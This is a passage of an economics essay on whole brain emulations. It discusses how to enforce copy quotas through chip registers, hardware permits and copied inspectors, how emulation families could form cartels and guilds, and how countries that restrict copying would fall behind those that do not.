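Bostrom doubts that people who value eudaemonic lives would pay for them without a subsidy, partly because their values may not last. If 1% of eudaemonic families lost their taste for such a life in each generation and no other families acquired it, only about 37% would be left after 100 generations. Emulations can copy themselves so fast that 100 generations might not take long. A subsidy could slow the loss by making such a life cheaper to maintain, but it wouldn't stop people from changing their minds.

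The government would also need inspectors to test whether a mind was eudaemonic, which would mean deciding whether it was conscious and whether it enjoyed music or friendship for its own sake. With a subsidy of 36, a mind that cost 70 and passed the test without being eudaemonic would cost its employer only 34, compared with 64 for a eudaemonic one. Selection would then favour the cheapest mind that could pass the test.

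## Enforcing the limits through hardware control and inspection

None of the measures described so far, from the minimum wage to the subsidy for eudaemonic agents, would work on John Smith's secret copies, because officials can't test, tax or count a mind that they don't know is running. To find the copies, a government could search for the files that store them or the computers that run them.

Inspectors would have almost no chance of finding covert copies by searching for files. Zanichelli and colleagues report a lowest estimate of 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 625 terabytes, for storing a human emulation. That would fit on about twenty large hard drives, and a fast network connection (100 gigabits a second) could transfer it in 14 hours. Anyone who has the file can copy it again. Hanson warned in 1994 that covert copying might happen even under a world government, perhaps hidden by cryptography.

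A stored mind does no work until someone runs it. Running it requires processors, power and cooling, which take money and space. Someone with a thousand stored copies and a computer big enough for one mind can run only one of them at full speed. Controlling processors therefore limits total runtime, which is what a well-designed quota would cap.

How hard the processors would be to hide depends on how many of them a mind needs.

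### How many minds today's chips could run

Engineers measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s, the number of additions, multiplications and similar steps it can do each second. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat estimates that emulating a human brain would take between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s. The range is wide because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation must include. Tracking the proteins inside each cell takes vastly more computation than a model in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold.

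In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) thinks 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is needed. These estimates are for any program that can do a brain's work. An emulation could need more because it has to reproduce a particular brain.

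Zanichelli and colleagues also made their own estimate of the computing power needed to run a moderately detailed model, which divides each neuron into five electrical compartments. It would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, which the AI company xAI built with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and which can in theory do about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. The model leaves out the lasting changes at synapses that store new memories, so a worker who had to learn on the job might need more computing power.

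The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that sellers had delivered about four million more. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the working stock has since grown at that rate, it is now equivalent to about 42 million H100s.

Epoch AI finds data centres below 100 megawatts harder to spot, so that is a reasonable size to consider for a hidden site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes a campus planned in Texas that would draw 2 gigawatts and hold the equivalent of 4.2 million H100s. At the same ratio, a 100-megawatt site would hold the equivalent of 210,000.

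| Source of estimate | FLOP/s per mind | H100s per mind | Minds on all AI chips | Minds on a hidden 100-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | 42 million | 210,000 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, moderate detail | 10<sup>20</sup> | 100,000 | 420 | 2 |
| Carlsmith, probably not exceeded | 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 million | 42 | 1, at a fifth of human speed |

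At 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s, all the world's AI chips together would need about nine months to give one mind a second of experience.

The table counts only processing power, and memory may matter more. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 625 terabytes would fill about 7,800 H100s. If each mind needs that much, the 42 million minds in the top row fall to about 5,400, and the hidden site holds 27. The spare processing power could run these minds faster, so total runtime might fall by much less than the number of minds. But Zanichelli and colleagues say that moving data between chips is now one of the main obstacles to simulating large brains. Every two years, processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of connections between chips has grown only 1.4-fold.

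If a mind needs thousands of chips with fast links between them, inspectors would have an easier job. Nobody could scatter the mind across home computers, and a government could track memory and networking equipment as well as processors.

The advantage would not last, though. AI data centres cost about $29 billion per gigawatt (Epoch AI, 2025), or roughly $14,000 for each H100-equivalent at the Texas ratio, so even on the lowest estimate a mind would need a $14,000 computer. Hanson's workers, by contrast, cost $1 a year. If electricity costs 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, each can draw no more than 2.3 watts. John Smith's 10,000 copies would then use less power than eight electric kettles, and a 100-megawatt site could hold more than 40 million such minds.

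In 1994, Hanson imagined computers with tiny mechanical parts that could run a mind at 260 times human speed on 16 watts. If power rises in proportion to speed, 10,000 minds at human speed would need about 600 watts, less than a toaster. By the time a copy costs $1 a year, its computer may fit in a cupboard. Hardware is therefore easiest to control while emulations are expensive, which is when they would lower wages least.

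### Records from chip makers and data centres

A government would probably start with chipmakers, because few companies design advanced AI chips and their sales records would show the maximum number of minds that could run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* already makes rough counts from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, but its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Officials could instead require makers to record each chip's serial number and buyer, and require owners to report every resale.

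Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Cooperation from a few firms and two governments would therefore cover most chips. But if the remaining owners still hold 29%, they have the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, enough for 12 million minds on the lowest estimate.

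Emulations might not run on AI chips. Some experimental processors imitate neurons directly and compute only when a neuron fires, which Zanichelli and colleagues think could cut the computing needed for a brain by a few orders of magnitude. One such machine, Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, compared with about 86 billion neurons in a human brain. A register would have to cover any processor that could run a mind efficiently, and it would need updating as engineers invented new ones.

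A register of data centres would record their locations, power supplies and cooling equipment. Epoch AI finds large sites using satellite images, building permits and company announcements, but the 13 large American sites described in its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held only about 15% of the world's AI computing power. A secret 100-megawatt site would cost about $2.9 billion at today's prices, so bankers, builders and the electricity company would know it existed, but they might not know its purpose. A power meter shows roughly how busy the computers are but not what they are doing, because a bank's fraud checks could use as much electricity as a thousand captive minds doing legal work.

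To find undeclared emulations, officials would need the chip operators' records. Owners often rent their chips out, as Amazon and Google do to the AI company Anthropic, so a list of owners doesn't identify the users. The law could make operators record each customer, the computing time it bought and the emulations it declared. Suppose each mind needs one chip to run at human speed, and a law firm declares 100 emulations but rents 150 chips. The other 50 could be running hidden copies, speeding up the declared ones or running the firm's accounting software, so an auditor would have to ask the firm what they were for.

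If the firm encrypts its work, the operator may be unable to check the firm's explanation. Accurate records also don't protect anyone from a firm that owns its computers.

### Chips that report their location or check a licence

A chip could carry a secret key and use it to sign replies to a server whose location is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply comes back within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because network congestion may have delayed it. The method can provide evidence of which country a chip is in, but not of what the chip is computing.

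American lawmakers are interested in tracking advanced chips to keep them out of China, a goal unrelated to emulations. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring a way to verify the location of exported chips. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software to do this. The United States has also begun to regulate the remote use of chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

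These measures would give a regulator of emulations some useful precedents, especially that renting out computing time can require a licence even when no hardware changes hands. But they would not enable the regulator to tell how many minds a licensed customer was running.

Researchers working on hardware-enabled guarantees want the chip itself to enforce the rules. In one type of design, a secure processor sits beside the main chip in a tamper-resistant case, checks each job, and blocks any that breaks the rules. For emulations, the processor might require a permit signed by a public registry, deduct runtime from the permit as the mind runs, and prevent the mind from starting if another machine is already using the permit.

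The processor would have to recognise an emulation to block it. If it blocked only programs labelled as minds, John Smith would remove the label. He could also rewrite the software to avoid a check for brain-like computations, and stripped-down minds assembled from rented modules might not resemble a brain anyway. The safest rule would block every program without a permit, but then a student who wrote a weather model would need official approval to run it.

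Chips already in service also lack these controls. The government could buy them back, or wait for them to wear out while new chips with the controls added capacity. If total capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, today's chips would make up less than 1% of it after five years. But they would still equal 42 million H100s, less any that had failed.

Sealed hardware has to withstand an attacker who owns it and has time to work on it. A team of emulated engineers running at 1,000 times human speed could put a thousand years of thought into the problem in one calendar year. Having to wait for laboratory equipment would slow them down, but regulators couldn't assume that hardware that had survived ten years of human attacks would survive a month of theirs.

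Under a permit system, whoever ran the registry could also stop any emulation by letting its permit expire, and a clerical error could have the same effect.

### What would deter a hidden workforce

An employer who cares only about money will obey the law if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking it

If a copy costs $10 a year and the going wage is $100, hiding a worker is worth $90 a year. To deter this, the penalty must be more than $9,000 if inspectors have a 1% chance of finding the worker each year, or more than $900 if they have a 10% chance. A law-breaking American fast-food firm today faces a chance close to 1%.

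Such a penalty would be hard to collect. Someone who hides 10,000 workers gains $900,000 a year and should face a fine of more than $90 million. If he owns only $10 million, no fine will deter him unless the chance of discovery is at least 9%. Confiscating his computers adds little to the penalty when each worker's hardware is cheap.

Slow courts would further weaken the threat of a fine. If the economy doubles every month and the offender's investments keep pace, he can pay a $9,000 fine due in six months by investing $141 now. To deter him as much as an immediate fine, the delayed fine would have to be 64 times higher or grow with the returns he could earn while waiting.

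Prison might not deter owners either, because an owner could leave a copy in charge of the site. That copy might not care much if the court ended it, since selection favours minds with that attitude. In a footnote to his 1994 article, Hanson suggests that every copy could be punished for the crimes of any one of them, a rule he calls workable though perhaps not the best. He adds that families could insure themselves where the penalty was a fine. Under such a rule, a family of a million copies with $100 each could pay the $90 million.

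An insurer would want to know what each member was doing before it set a price, so it might do some of the inspectors' work. Copies who had separated from the offender years ago and had no way to stop him would bear the cost, though they would have a strong reason to report him.

### Stolen minds

Some hidden copies would be stolen. Hanson warned that pirates could turn a single stolen copy into millions of slaves. Shulman expects the incentive to pirate emulations to be greater than for any software today, because emulated labour would make up a much larger share of a firm's costs. A firm that copied a stolen engineer could replace most of its payroll, saving far more than it would by pirating a spreadsheet program.

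The victim can't undo the theft, because the thief may have made more copies and sent them elsewhere. Hanson therefore expected emulations to be somewhat paranoid about security. They might prefer physical bodies, with skulls rigged to destroy the brain if anyone broke in. Without strong cryptography, they might be afraid to travel as data. An emulation with a rigged skull will want a backup in case the mechanism goes off by accident, and will then have to protect the backup.

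Controls on hardware would limit what a thief could do with a stolen mind file. Running ten thousand enslaved copies would take at least as many processors as running ten thousand willing ones. If legal chips could run a mind only with its recent consent, the thief would also have to find illegal chips. Many emulations who objected to a copy quota might welcome this protection, so a government could find it easier to introduce permits as a defence against kidnapping than as a limit on reproduction. It could then use the same permits to enforce the quota as well.

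Theft also leaves someone to complain. John Smith's copies agree with his plan, but a stolen lawyer has free relatives who want to find her and know how she works. They might recognize her phrasing in a rival firm's contracts, but this would help only if her captors sold work that showed some trace of its author.

In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson described a search of every possible computer. The size of that job depends on which estimate in the table is right. If a mind needs 100,000 H100s, the computers would be the size of warehouses, and inspectors could visit them all. If a mind needs 2.3 watts, a computer running one could be hidden in a refrigerator, so inspectors would have to search household appliances too.

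### Inspectors copied from one trusted mind

Human inspectors would struggle even at a registered site. If its emulations run at 1,000 times human speed, one day's notice gives them nearly three years of subjective time, in which they could put illegal workers into storage and falsify the records. Shulman thinks a country might find it difficult to enforce its rules on emulations without emulated police, who could run as fast as the emulations they watched.

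Shulman's method starts with one candidate whose motives seem right. Examiners save the candidate's state and make copies, which they test by questioning them, staging situations that would tempt a dishonest officer, and observing the software while it runs. If the candidate passes, the government can start any number of inspectors from the saved state, all with the same loyalties. Experience might change those loyalties, so each inspector works only briefly before a fresh copy of the saved state replaces it. The candidate has to accept this replacement beforehand, which is why Shulman looks to superorganisms for inspectors.

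A dishonest candidate could still pass the tests, since emulations may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Examiners can repeat a test on fresh copies that don't remember the previous attempt, and vary it until they find a weakness, but they can't test every situation.

Inspectors copied from one mind all share any undetected weakness in it. A lie that fools one will probably fool the rest, and a criminal who steals the mind's saved state can run copies of it and test lies on them until one works. Human police officers are less consistent, but they don't all fail in the same way. A government could reduce this risk by using several unrelated minds as inspectors.

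Shulman proposes joint inspection teams for rival states because neither state would trust inspectors copied from the other's officials. Each state contributes copies of a mind it trusts, and the copies work together inside a program that protects them from tampering and whose code everyone can read. All the copies receive the same sensory feeds, and each can independently alert the outside world if it finds a violation or a teammate misbehaves. Messages must be public and short enough that nobody can hide coded messages in them.

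To protect the inspected country's secrets, Shulman proposes regularly returning the inspectors to their saved state. They can then examine a weapons laboratory and report only that it complies with the agreement, because the reset erases their memory of everything else. The inspected country has to trust that the reset happens and that no recording survives, and the other side has to trust that the country hasn't fed the inspectors false images. Both sides depend on the computer that runs the inspectors, so they would have to check that hardware by other means first.

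Resets also make long investigations difficult. An inspector who remembers only one day will miss a fraud that takes six months to become visible. The team could leave notes for its successors, but notes can also expose secrets, and someone who altered them could mislead every later team.

### What inspectors would cost

Shulman imagines that there might be one inspector for each of the other residents. If inspectors run at the same speed as the people they watch, and there are *k* inspectors for each of those people, they use *k*/(1 + *k*) of all runtime. This is half if there is one inspector per person watched, and about 1% if there is one per hundred.

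The first arrangement doubles the cost of running each resident. If employers pay for it and the elasticity of labour demand is 3, only an eighth as many residents will find work. Enforcement would then reduce the population more than many of the rules themselves. With one inspector per hundred residents, employment would fall by only about 3%.

The cheaper arrangement, random inspection, can still catch persistent offenders. Suppose inspectors choose residents at random, so that each is watched 1% of the time. An offence that takes one hour has a 1% chance of being seen, while an offence repeated in 500 separate hours has a chance of more than 99% of being seen at least once. Task copies would be harder to catch, because most would finish their hour without meeting an inspector. A hidden copy would not be on the list of residents, so inspectors would have to find it through the people who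 bought its computer or sold its work.

The inspectors would themselves break several of the rules. They are short-lived copies who do nothing but work, so a leisure law would have to exempt them. So would a copy quota, because with one inspector for each resident, they would make up half the population and all be descended from a few people. The government would then have created the largest copy family in the world, even though it was worried about selection.

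### The danger to privacy and liberty

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about one full-time officer for every 180 people in 1989, so even one copied inspector per hundred residents would watch a population more closely. The Stasi also had to recruit and pay its officers and could not be sure they would obey, whereas copied inspectors would already have been tested for loyalty. A government could go from one inspector per hundred residents to one per resident as fast as it could buy the computers.

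Shulman acknowledges that the same inspectors could enforce a liberal constitution or a totalitarian one. Which one they enforced would depend on their instructions and on who chose the saved state. An inspector could read a lawyer's files, report that she had broken no law and then be reset, which would protect her clients from gossip but not from a law that forbade criticism of the government. Joint teams chosen by opposing parties might protect them from such a law, because any member could raise the alarm about an abuse, but only while there was an opposition to choose members and a public free to respond.

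A government could lower the risk by limiting what inspectors may look at. To enforce a copy quota, a tax on copies or a ban on mind theft, inspectors need to know how much runtime each family uses and whether each copy agreed to run. They can learn most of that by checking machines and interviewing each copy briefly in private. But they would have to read a copy's thoughts to tell whether it is really resting, as a leisure law requires, or enjoys music for its own sake, as Bostrom's subsidy requires.

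## Cartels, guilds and copy families that restrict their own numbers

Copies could also keep their pay up without inspectors or legal quotas by agreeing to make fewer of themselves. In 1994, Hanson compared training an emulation to writing software. A family of copies may spend heavily to train one lawyer, then need to recover the money from the fees her copies charge. If every copy is free to make more copies, competition brings fees down to running costs and the family can't recover what it spent. Hanson thought some families might therefore decide centrally how many copies to make, while others could rely on informal understandings.

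In an io9 interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Robin Hanson divided the wage for a job into the cost of the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. Training adds little to the wage when many copies share its cost. If training costs $1 million and a million copies split it, each has to earn one extra dollar. But if only one family has the skill, it has no competitors and can choose its price.

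### What a family would charge

Suppose each copy costs *c* to run and the elasticity of labour demand is *e*. If *e* is above 1, a family with no competitors makes the most profit by charging

*c* / (1 − 1/*e*)

If the elasticity of demand is 3, the family's most profitable price is 1.5 times the running cost. This price leaves about 30% of the copies and yields about 15% of the original wage bill, as does the copying tax that raises the most money, but the family keeps the proceeds. At an elasticity of 1.5, the most profitable price is three times the running cost. At 1 or below, the family gains by raising its price until customers become more sensitive to it.

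In the earlier example, a handful of lawyers would make copies at a wage of 12 and the rest would refuse below 60. If all the willing lawyers belonged to one family, it would earn the most by charging 18 when the elasticity of demand is 3. It would charge just under 60 only if the elasticity were about 1.25 or less. In both cases the reluctant lawyers stay out of the market, so the family's restraint raises pay without slowing selection.

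Competition quickly reduces the markup. If *n* families with the same costs each decide independently how many copies to make, the price is

*c* / (1 − 1/(*ne*))

At an elasticity of 3, two families charge 20% above cost and ten charge about 3% above it. Peter McCluskey, reviewing Hanson's *The Age of Em* in 2016, asked whether emulations would earn 50% more than subsistence or only 1% more, and thought the difference important. At the same elasticity, this formula gives a 50% markup with a single family and a 1% markup with about 34 families.

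Even these small markups depend on each family committing in advance to a number of copies, perhaps by renting hardware. If families can make a copy whenever a customer wants one, they compete on price, and two families are enough to bring the price down to cost.

### Superorganisms

Both formulas treat a family as a single decision-maker, but in a family of a million lawyers, each one could make another copy and undercut the rest.

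Shulman argues that a superorganism wouldn't have this problem because its members would accept deletion to further the group's aims. He thinks people with suitable attitudes already exist. Some agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which replacement by a recent copy would largely preserve. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teleportation that destroys the body and builds a duplicate elsewhere. Other emulations might see deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do.

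An emulation who cares only about her own descendants also has a reason to make them loyal to one another. If she creates two copies and cares about both equally, she is likely to get more of what she wants when each cares equally about the other.

Shulman expects superorganisms to invest in improving themselves. But if an improved emulation copied itself as often as possible, wages would fall to subsistence and its customers would get most of the benefit. Patents and copyrights might help, but he expects great practical and ethical difficulties in applying them to people. The members of a superorganism could limit their numbers without going to court, because none of them would want to undercut the others.

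Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that loyalty and shared values are common in small groups, such as teams and firms, but much weaker across nations. Keeping values aligned may be hard, because copies that adapt to different jobs may also come to want different things. Shulman's solution is to replace each worker regularly with a fresh copy of one trusted mind. Hanson objected that this would discard much of what the workers had learned, since there may be no easy way to merge their experience. The mind that is best on average might also be worse at every job than a specialist. And humans already seem well adapted to loyal teamwork, so making them more loyal might reduce other abilities, such as mental agility.

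Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits that Shulman describes. Before a copy exists, its original can agree to the terms of the copy's life, including that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft and enslavement by other families. Applying the same rules within a family would require little more.

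The original could similarly agree that her copies would not copy themselves further. But someone would have to enforce that promise, so Hanson's alternative needs courts, which a superorganism could do without.

His reply is stronger against a worldwide superorganism than against one family controlling one trade. He accepts that all the workers in some range of jobs may be copies of a single intensively trained emulation, and that these copies would cooperate somewhat more easily. Such a group could set prices if no other family had its skills.

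### Agreements between families

Most trades would probably have several capable copy families. Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive families to earn most wages, and *The Age of Em* describes each family negotiating over labour as a unit. The families in a trade could try to act together as one seller.

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, give the standard test of whether such an agreement can last. Suppose *n* families split the profit that a single family would make. If one of them secretly undercuts the others, it takes the whole profit until they notice. After that everyone competes and nobody makes a profit. If a dollar that arrives one detection period from now is worth *δ* today, cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − *δ*) shares of the profit, and cheating once is worth *n* shares. The families can therefore keep the agreement if

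*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The number of families that can cooperate depends on the interest rate and on how long it takes to notice cheating.

| Time to notice cheating | Most families, if money doubles every month | Most families, at 3% interest a year |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 2 | about 400 |
| One week | 6 | about 1,800 |
| One day | about 44 | about 12,000 |
| One hour | about 1,000 | about 300,000 |

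Fast growth makes agreements harder to keep because it makes future profits worth less today. But emulations could detect cheating faster. An auditor running at 1,000 times human speed can do nearly six weeks' work in an hour, at about the same cost as at human speed, because running cost is roughly proportional to speed. With audits that fast, Hanson's 1,000 leading families could just barely keep an agreement, even if they all worked in the same trade.

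The same test shows why control within a family matters. If each of a million copies could decide for itself whether to make more, the others would have to notice cheating within four seconds.

The table assumes that total profits stay constant. If profits double every month along with the economy, next month's profit is worth as much today as this month's, and any number of families could cooperate. If profits double every two months and cheating is detected within a day, about 87 families could cooperate instead of 44. But these figures assume that the same families keep the whole market as it grows. Levenstein and Suslow describe a study by George Symeonidis that found collusion was most likely in industries with moderate growth. He suggests that very rapid growth creates uncertainty and attracts newcomers.

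A shortage of hardware could also help the families. A cheater can take the whole market only if it finds enough computers to serve it. If it can only double its numbers before the others notice, cheating gains it one extra share of the profit, however many families there are. It would then lose more than it gained, even if detection took almost a month. But the shortage would also slow the other families' retaliation, so the protection is weaker than this suggests.

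*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein 2011) provides some evidence against relying too heavily on the interest rate. It reports that market interest rates did not significantly affect how long international cartels lasted, but changes in individual firms' discount rates did. A copy family that urgently needed money might cheat even when interest rates were low.

### Newcomers

An agreement among existing families does not bind people who have yet to be scanned. If a copy costs $1 a year to run and the agreed price is $1.50, a newcomer can charge $1.45 and still make a profit. The established families can admit the newcomer, but then they have to share the profit, and the offer attracts more newcomers. If cheating takes one day to detect, a cartel of 44 families would be at its limit, and a 45th could break it.

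Scanning would be expensive at first. According to a rough estimate in *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, scanning a human brain in a year would take 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers and about 16,000 microscopes, whose components would cost $1 billion to $2 billion. At a profit of 50 cents a year per copy, an investor would need at least two billion copies working for a year to pay for the components. If copies still cost $10,000 a year, with the same 50% markup, the minimum would be 200,000. The investor could also reuse the microscopes for the next brain.

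Existing copy families could enter a trade by retraining, without a new scan. Three years of legal study at 1,000 times human speed would take just over a day. At $1 per subjective year, the student's runtime would cost $3, though there would be other costs and learning on the job would take longer. A lawyers' cartel would therefore have to keep out emulated accountants who retrain, as well as newly scanned lawyers.

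The cartel could threaten to make so many copies that no newcomer could profit. Levenstein and Suslow describe research by Fiona Scott Morton on shipping cartels that did something similar. A typical price war against a new shipping line might last three months, with prices 50% lower on the new line's routes. The cartels often drove out small and financially weak rivals. Emulations could start a price war within hours by copying themselves, which could discourage someone who had to pay a billion dollars for a scan.

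Keeping a newcomer out for good would be much harder. A defeated family can store its trained lawyer for almost nothing and bring her back when prices rise, so the cartel could never safely raise them again.

Customers might also pay for a newcomer's scan, since they would gain from lower prices even if the newcomer made no profit. Buyers of bromine and potash tried to avoid cartels by producing their own, and buyers of rayon spread rumours that cartel members were cheating, hoping to make others cheat too. But large customers don't always resist cartels. Some members of a cartel that sold graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use to melt scrap, gave big buyers discounts that smaller buyers didn't get.

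Hanson expects firms and cities to be wary of strong copy families for a different reason, favouritism. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, another post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that industrial societies had to weaken family clans because they favoured relatives over better-qualified outsiders and discouraged people from moving or changing jobs. Copy families would have even stronger reasons to favour their own members, so he predicts employers will avoid depending on any one of them. Dividing work among several families would also make it harder for one family to set the price.

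### What guilds needed from the state

For centuries, European craftsmen limited their own numbers through guilds, which controlled who could practise a trade in a town. In seventeenth-century Paris, a city of half a million people, the metal-engravers' guild allowed at most 20 masters and the clockmakers' guild at most 72. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) reports that a sixteenth-century Parisian journeyman had to pay the guild about nine years' wages to become a master grocer.

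Public courts helped guilds enforce their limits by fining members who exceeded their production quotas and outsiders who worked without permission. In 1662, a court in Bohemia fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild. Ogilvie argues that guilds shared their profits with rulers in return for this help. One German weavers' guild spent the equivalent of 115 days of a master's earnings every year on lobbying and disputes with outsiders.

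Guilds weakened where rulers gave them less support. The English crown became reluctant to charter guilds outside London, and the towns that could still establish them had no authority beyond their walls. Industry moved to the countryside and to places such as Birmingham and Manchester, where guilds had little or no power. Only a quarter of the English guilds that existed in 1500 survived to 1600. In most of continental Europe, guilds persuaded governments to protect them from rural competitors and lasted until the late eighteenth century or beyond.

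The historian S. R. Epstein took a more favourable view of guilds, arguing that people broke guild rules too often for the privileges to have much economic effect. Ogilvie replies that the rules still forced competitors into a riskier illegal trade, and that outsiders would not have paid so much to join or bribe guilds if membership had been worth nothing. Epstein also claimed that a group of German worsted-weaving guilds did not ration entry, because masters could take unlimited apprentices, but *The Trouble with Guilds* reports that these guilds imposed quotas in 1611 and later tightened them.

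Whether Epstein or Ogilvie is right about guilds, a cartel of copies would have little hope of holding up prices without government support. On Epstein's account, guilds had trouble doing this even with official help, and on Ogilvie's, they succeeded because of it.

Defenders of guilds have also argued that restricting entry paid for training, which resembles Hanson's reason for families to control copying. According to the University of Cambridge's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, guilds that ran apprenticeships probably did some good, but 60% of Italian guilds had no training requirement, and between a third and a half of guild apprentices dropped out. Even a copy family that did pay for training might keep its prices high long after it had recovered the cost.

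### How long cartels last

Modern cartels usually can't rely on courts to enforce their agreements. Levenstein and Suslow found average lifetimes of 3.7 to 10 years across studies of many cartels. Some collapsed within a year, while the De Beers diamond cartel lasted about a century before its first breakdown. In one large sample, the average cartel charged 45% above cost, close to the markup a single family would choose at an elasticity of 3. These samples may be unrepresentative, because researchers know most about cartels that prosecutors caught or that left good records.

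It's hard to say how the five-year life of a typical cartel would translate to emulations. Hanson's rough guess is that their era would last only a year or two by the calendar, so a cartel lasting five calendar years could outlive it. But a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would experience five years in less than two days. An economy growing 3% a year completes about a fifth of a doubling in five years, which would take about six days in an economy that doubles monthly. Six days is probably the better guide if newcomers end most agreements, since faster growth would bring investors and scanning equipment sooner.

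Newcomers ended just over a third of the cartels in the 19 industries that Levenstein and Suslow examined in detail, more than any other cause. Disputes over how to divide the market ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than a tenth. In broader samples, cheating and internal disputes together accounted for between 24% and 59% of breakdowns. The condition for *n* families may therefore exaggerate the importance of cheating, and it leaves out newcomers.

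The number of members also matters less than the formula implies. In one American sample, 52% of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones. Large cartels often relied on trade associations to collect information and organise the agreement. Other cartels sold everything through one office, so no member could secretly offer a lower price. Families of lawyers could do the same by sending every client to a shared office that assigned the work.

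Successful cartels also plan for honest mistakes. Members of a citric acid cartel in the 1990s compared their sales every month, and a firm that sold more than its share in one year had to buy citric acid the next year from a firm that had sold less than its share. Levenstein found that cartels with arrangements like this were less likely to break up, while cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up.

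Families with different minimum pay demands would struggle to agree on a price. If the elasticity of demand were 3, a family willing to work for 12 would prefer a price of 18, while one that insisted on 60 would prefer 90. Similarly, American pasta makers in the 1930s had such different costs that they couldn't agree on a price even while the government was encouraging industries to cooperate.

Governments can also break cartels up. The US Justice Department prosecuted more than 500 between 1961 and 2013 (Levenstein and Suslow 2015, *Price-Fixing Hits Home*). A government that wanted fewer copies might exempt copy families from competition law, as Japan did for its exporters, whose cartels lasted ten years on average in one sample. The government would then be supporting a private quota, and the families would decide how strict it was and keep the profit.

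### Who gets the gain

A higher price does not necessarily give each copy a better life. If a copy's work sells for $1.50 and costs $1 to produce, whoever runs the family decides what happens to the other 50 cents. Guild masters often kept their journeymen's wages down while charging customers more. A family's central office could do the same to its copies.

Someone who plans to copy herself has some reason to have the money shared fairly among the copies. If she expects to wake up as one of them and doesn't know which, agreeing to let one copy keep everything would be risky. But this doesn't protect members of a superorganism, who care more about its aims than about their own comfort. Shulman expects a superorganism to spend its profits on other projects or on more experiments, which would end with the deletion of most of the copies involved.

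Selection also favours families that invest. Suppose two families each earn an extra $1 million in an economy that doubles every month. One spends the money on time off for its members. The other invests it, and if the investment grows as fast as the economy, that family has about $4 billion after a year. It could use this to train its members for new trades or pay for scans of promising recruits. The family that took time off would own a shrinking share of the economy, even if its members lived better.

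That family could still keep its way of life as long as nobody else learned its trade. In a fully competitive market, it would have to give up any leisure that didn't improve its work. With a protected skill and prices 50% above its running costs, its members could spend a third of their income on music, friendship or rest.

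## Agreements between states, and competition from those that stay out

A country with a generous leisure law faces competition from countries that can do the same work without one. Bostrom argues that a local power could control selection among its own residents, but that selection would then "simply reemerge at a higher level", among the powers themselves. Unless a country's rules maximised its output, less scrupulous countries would outgrow it, and it would become marginal, go extinct or repeal the rules. A government that foresaw this might repeal them before any rival had overtaken it.

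Something similar happened when farming spread. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers. But farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Most people would probably not have chosen this, but no single band could have stopped it by refusing to farm.

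Shulman thinks that if emulations let economies double every few weeks, a country that allows self-sacrificing workers could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might drop their own restrictions to avoid this. If they didn't, the leading country could spread its values as it grew, or become strong enough to disarm them.

### How a rule becomes a 64-fold gap

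Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One leaves copying alone and doubles its output every month. The other protects its copies and doubles every two months. After a year the first economy has grown 4,096-fold and the second 64-fold, so the first is 64 times larger. If the economies double every *a* and *b* months, the gap after *t* months is

2<sup>*t*/*a* − *t*/*b*</sup>

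A rule that slows growth less gives a country more time. If it cuts the number of doublings by a tenth, the gap is 2.3-fold after one year and 64-fold after five. At today's growth rates, a country growing at 1.5% a year would take about 280 years to fall that far behind one growing at 3%.

Assadi thinks countries can keep costly rules now partly because people live far above subsistence, and partly because technology changes too quickly for the best-adapted institutions to take over before conditions change again. His example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer.

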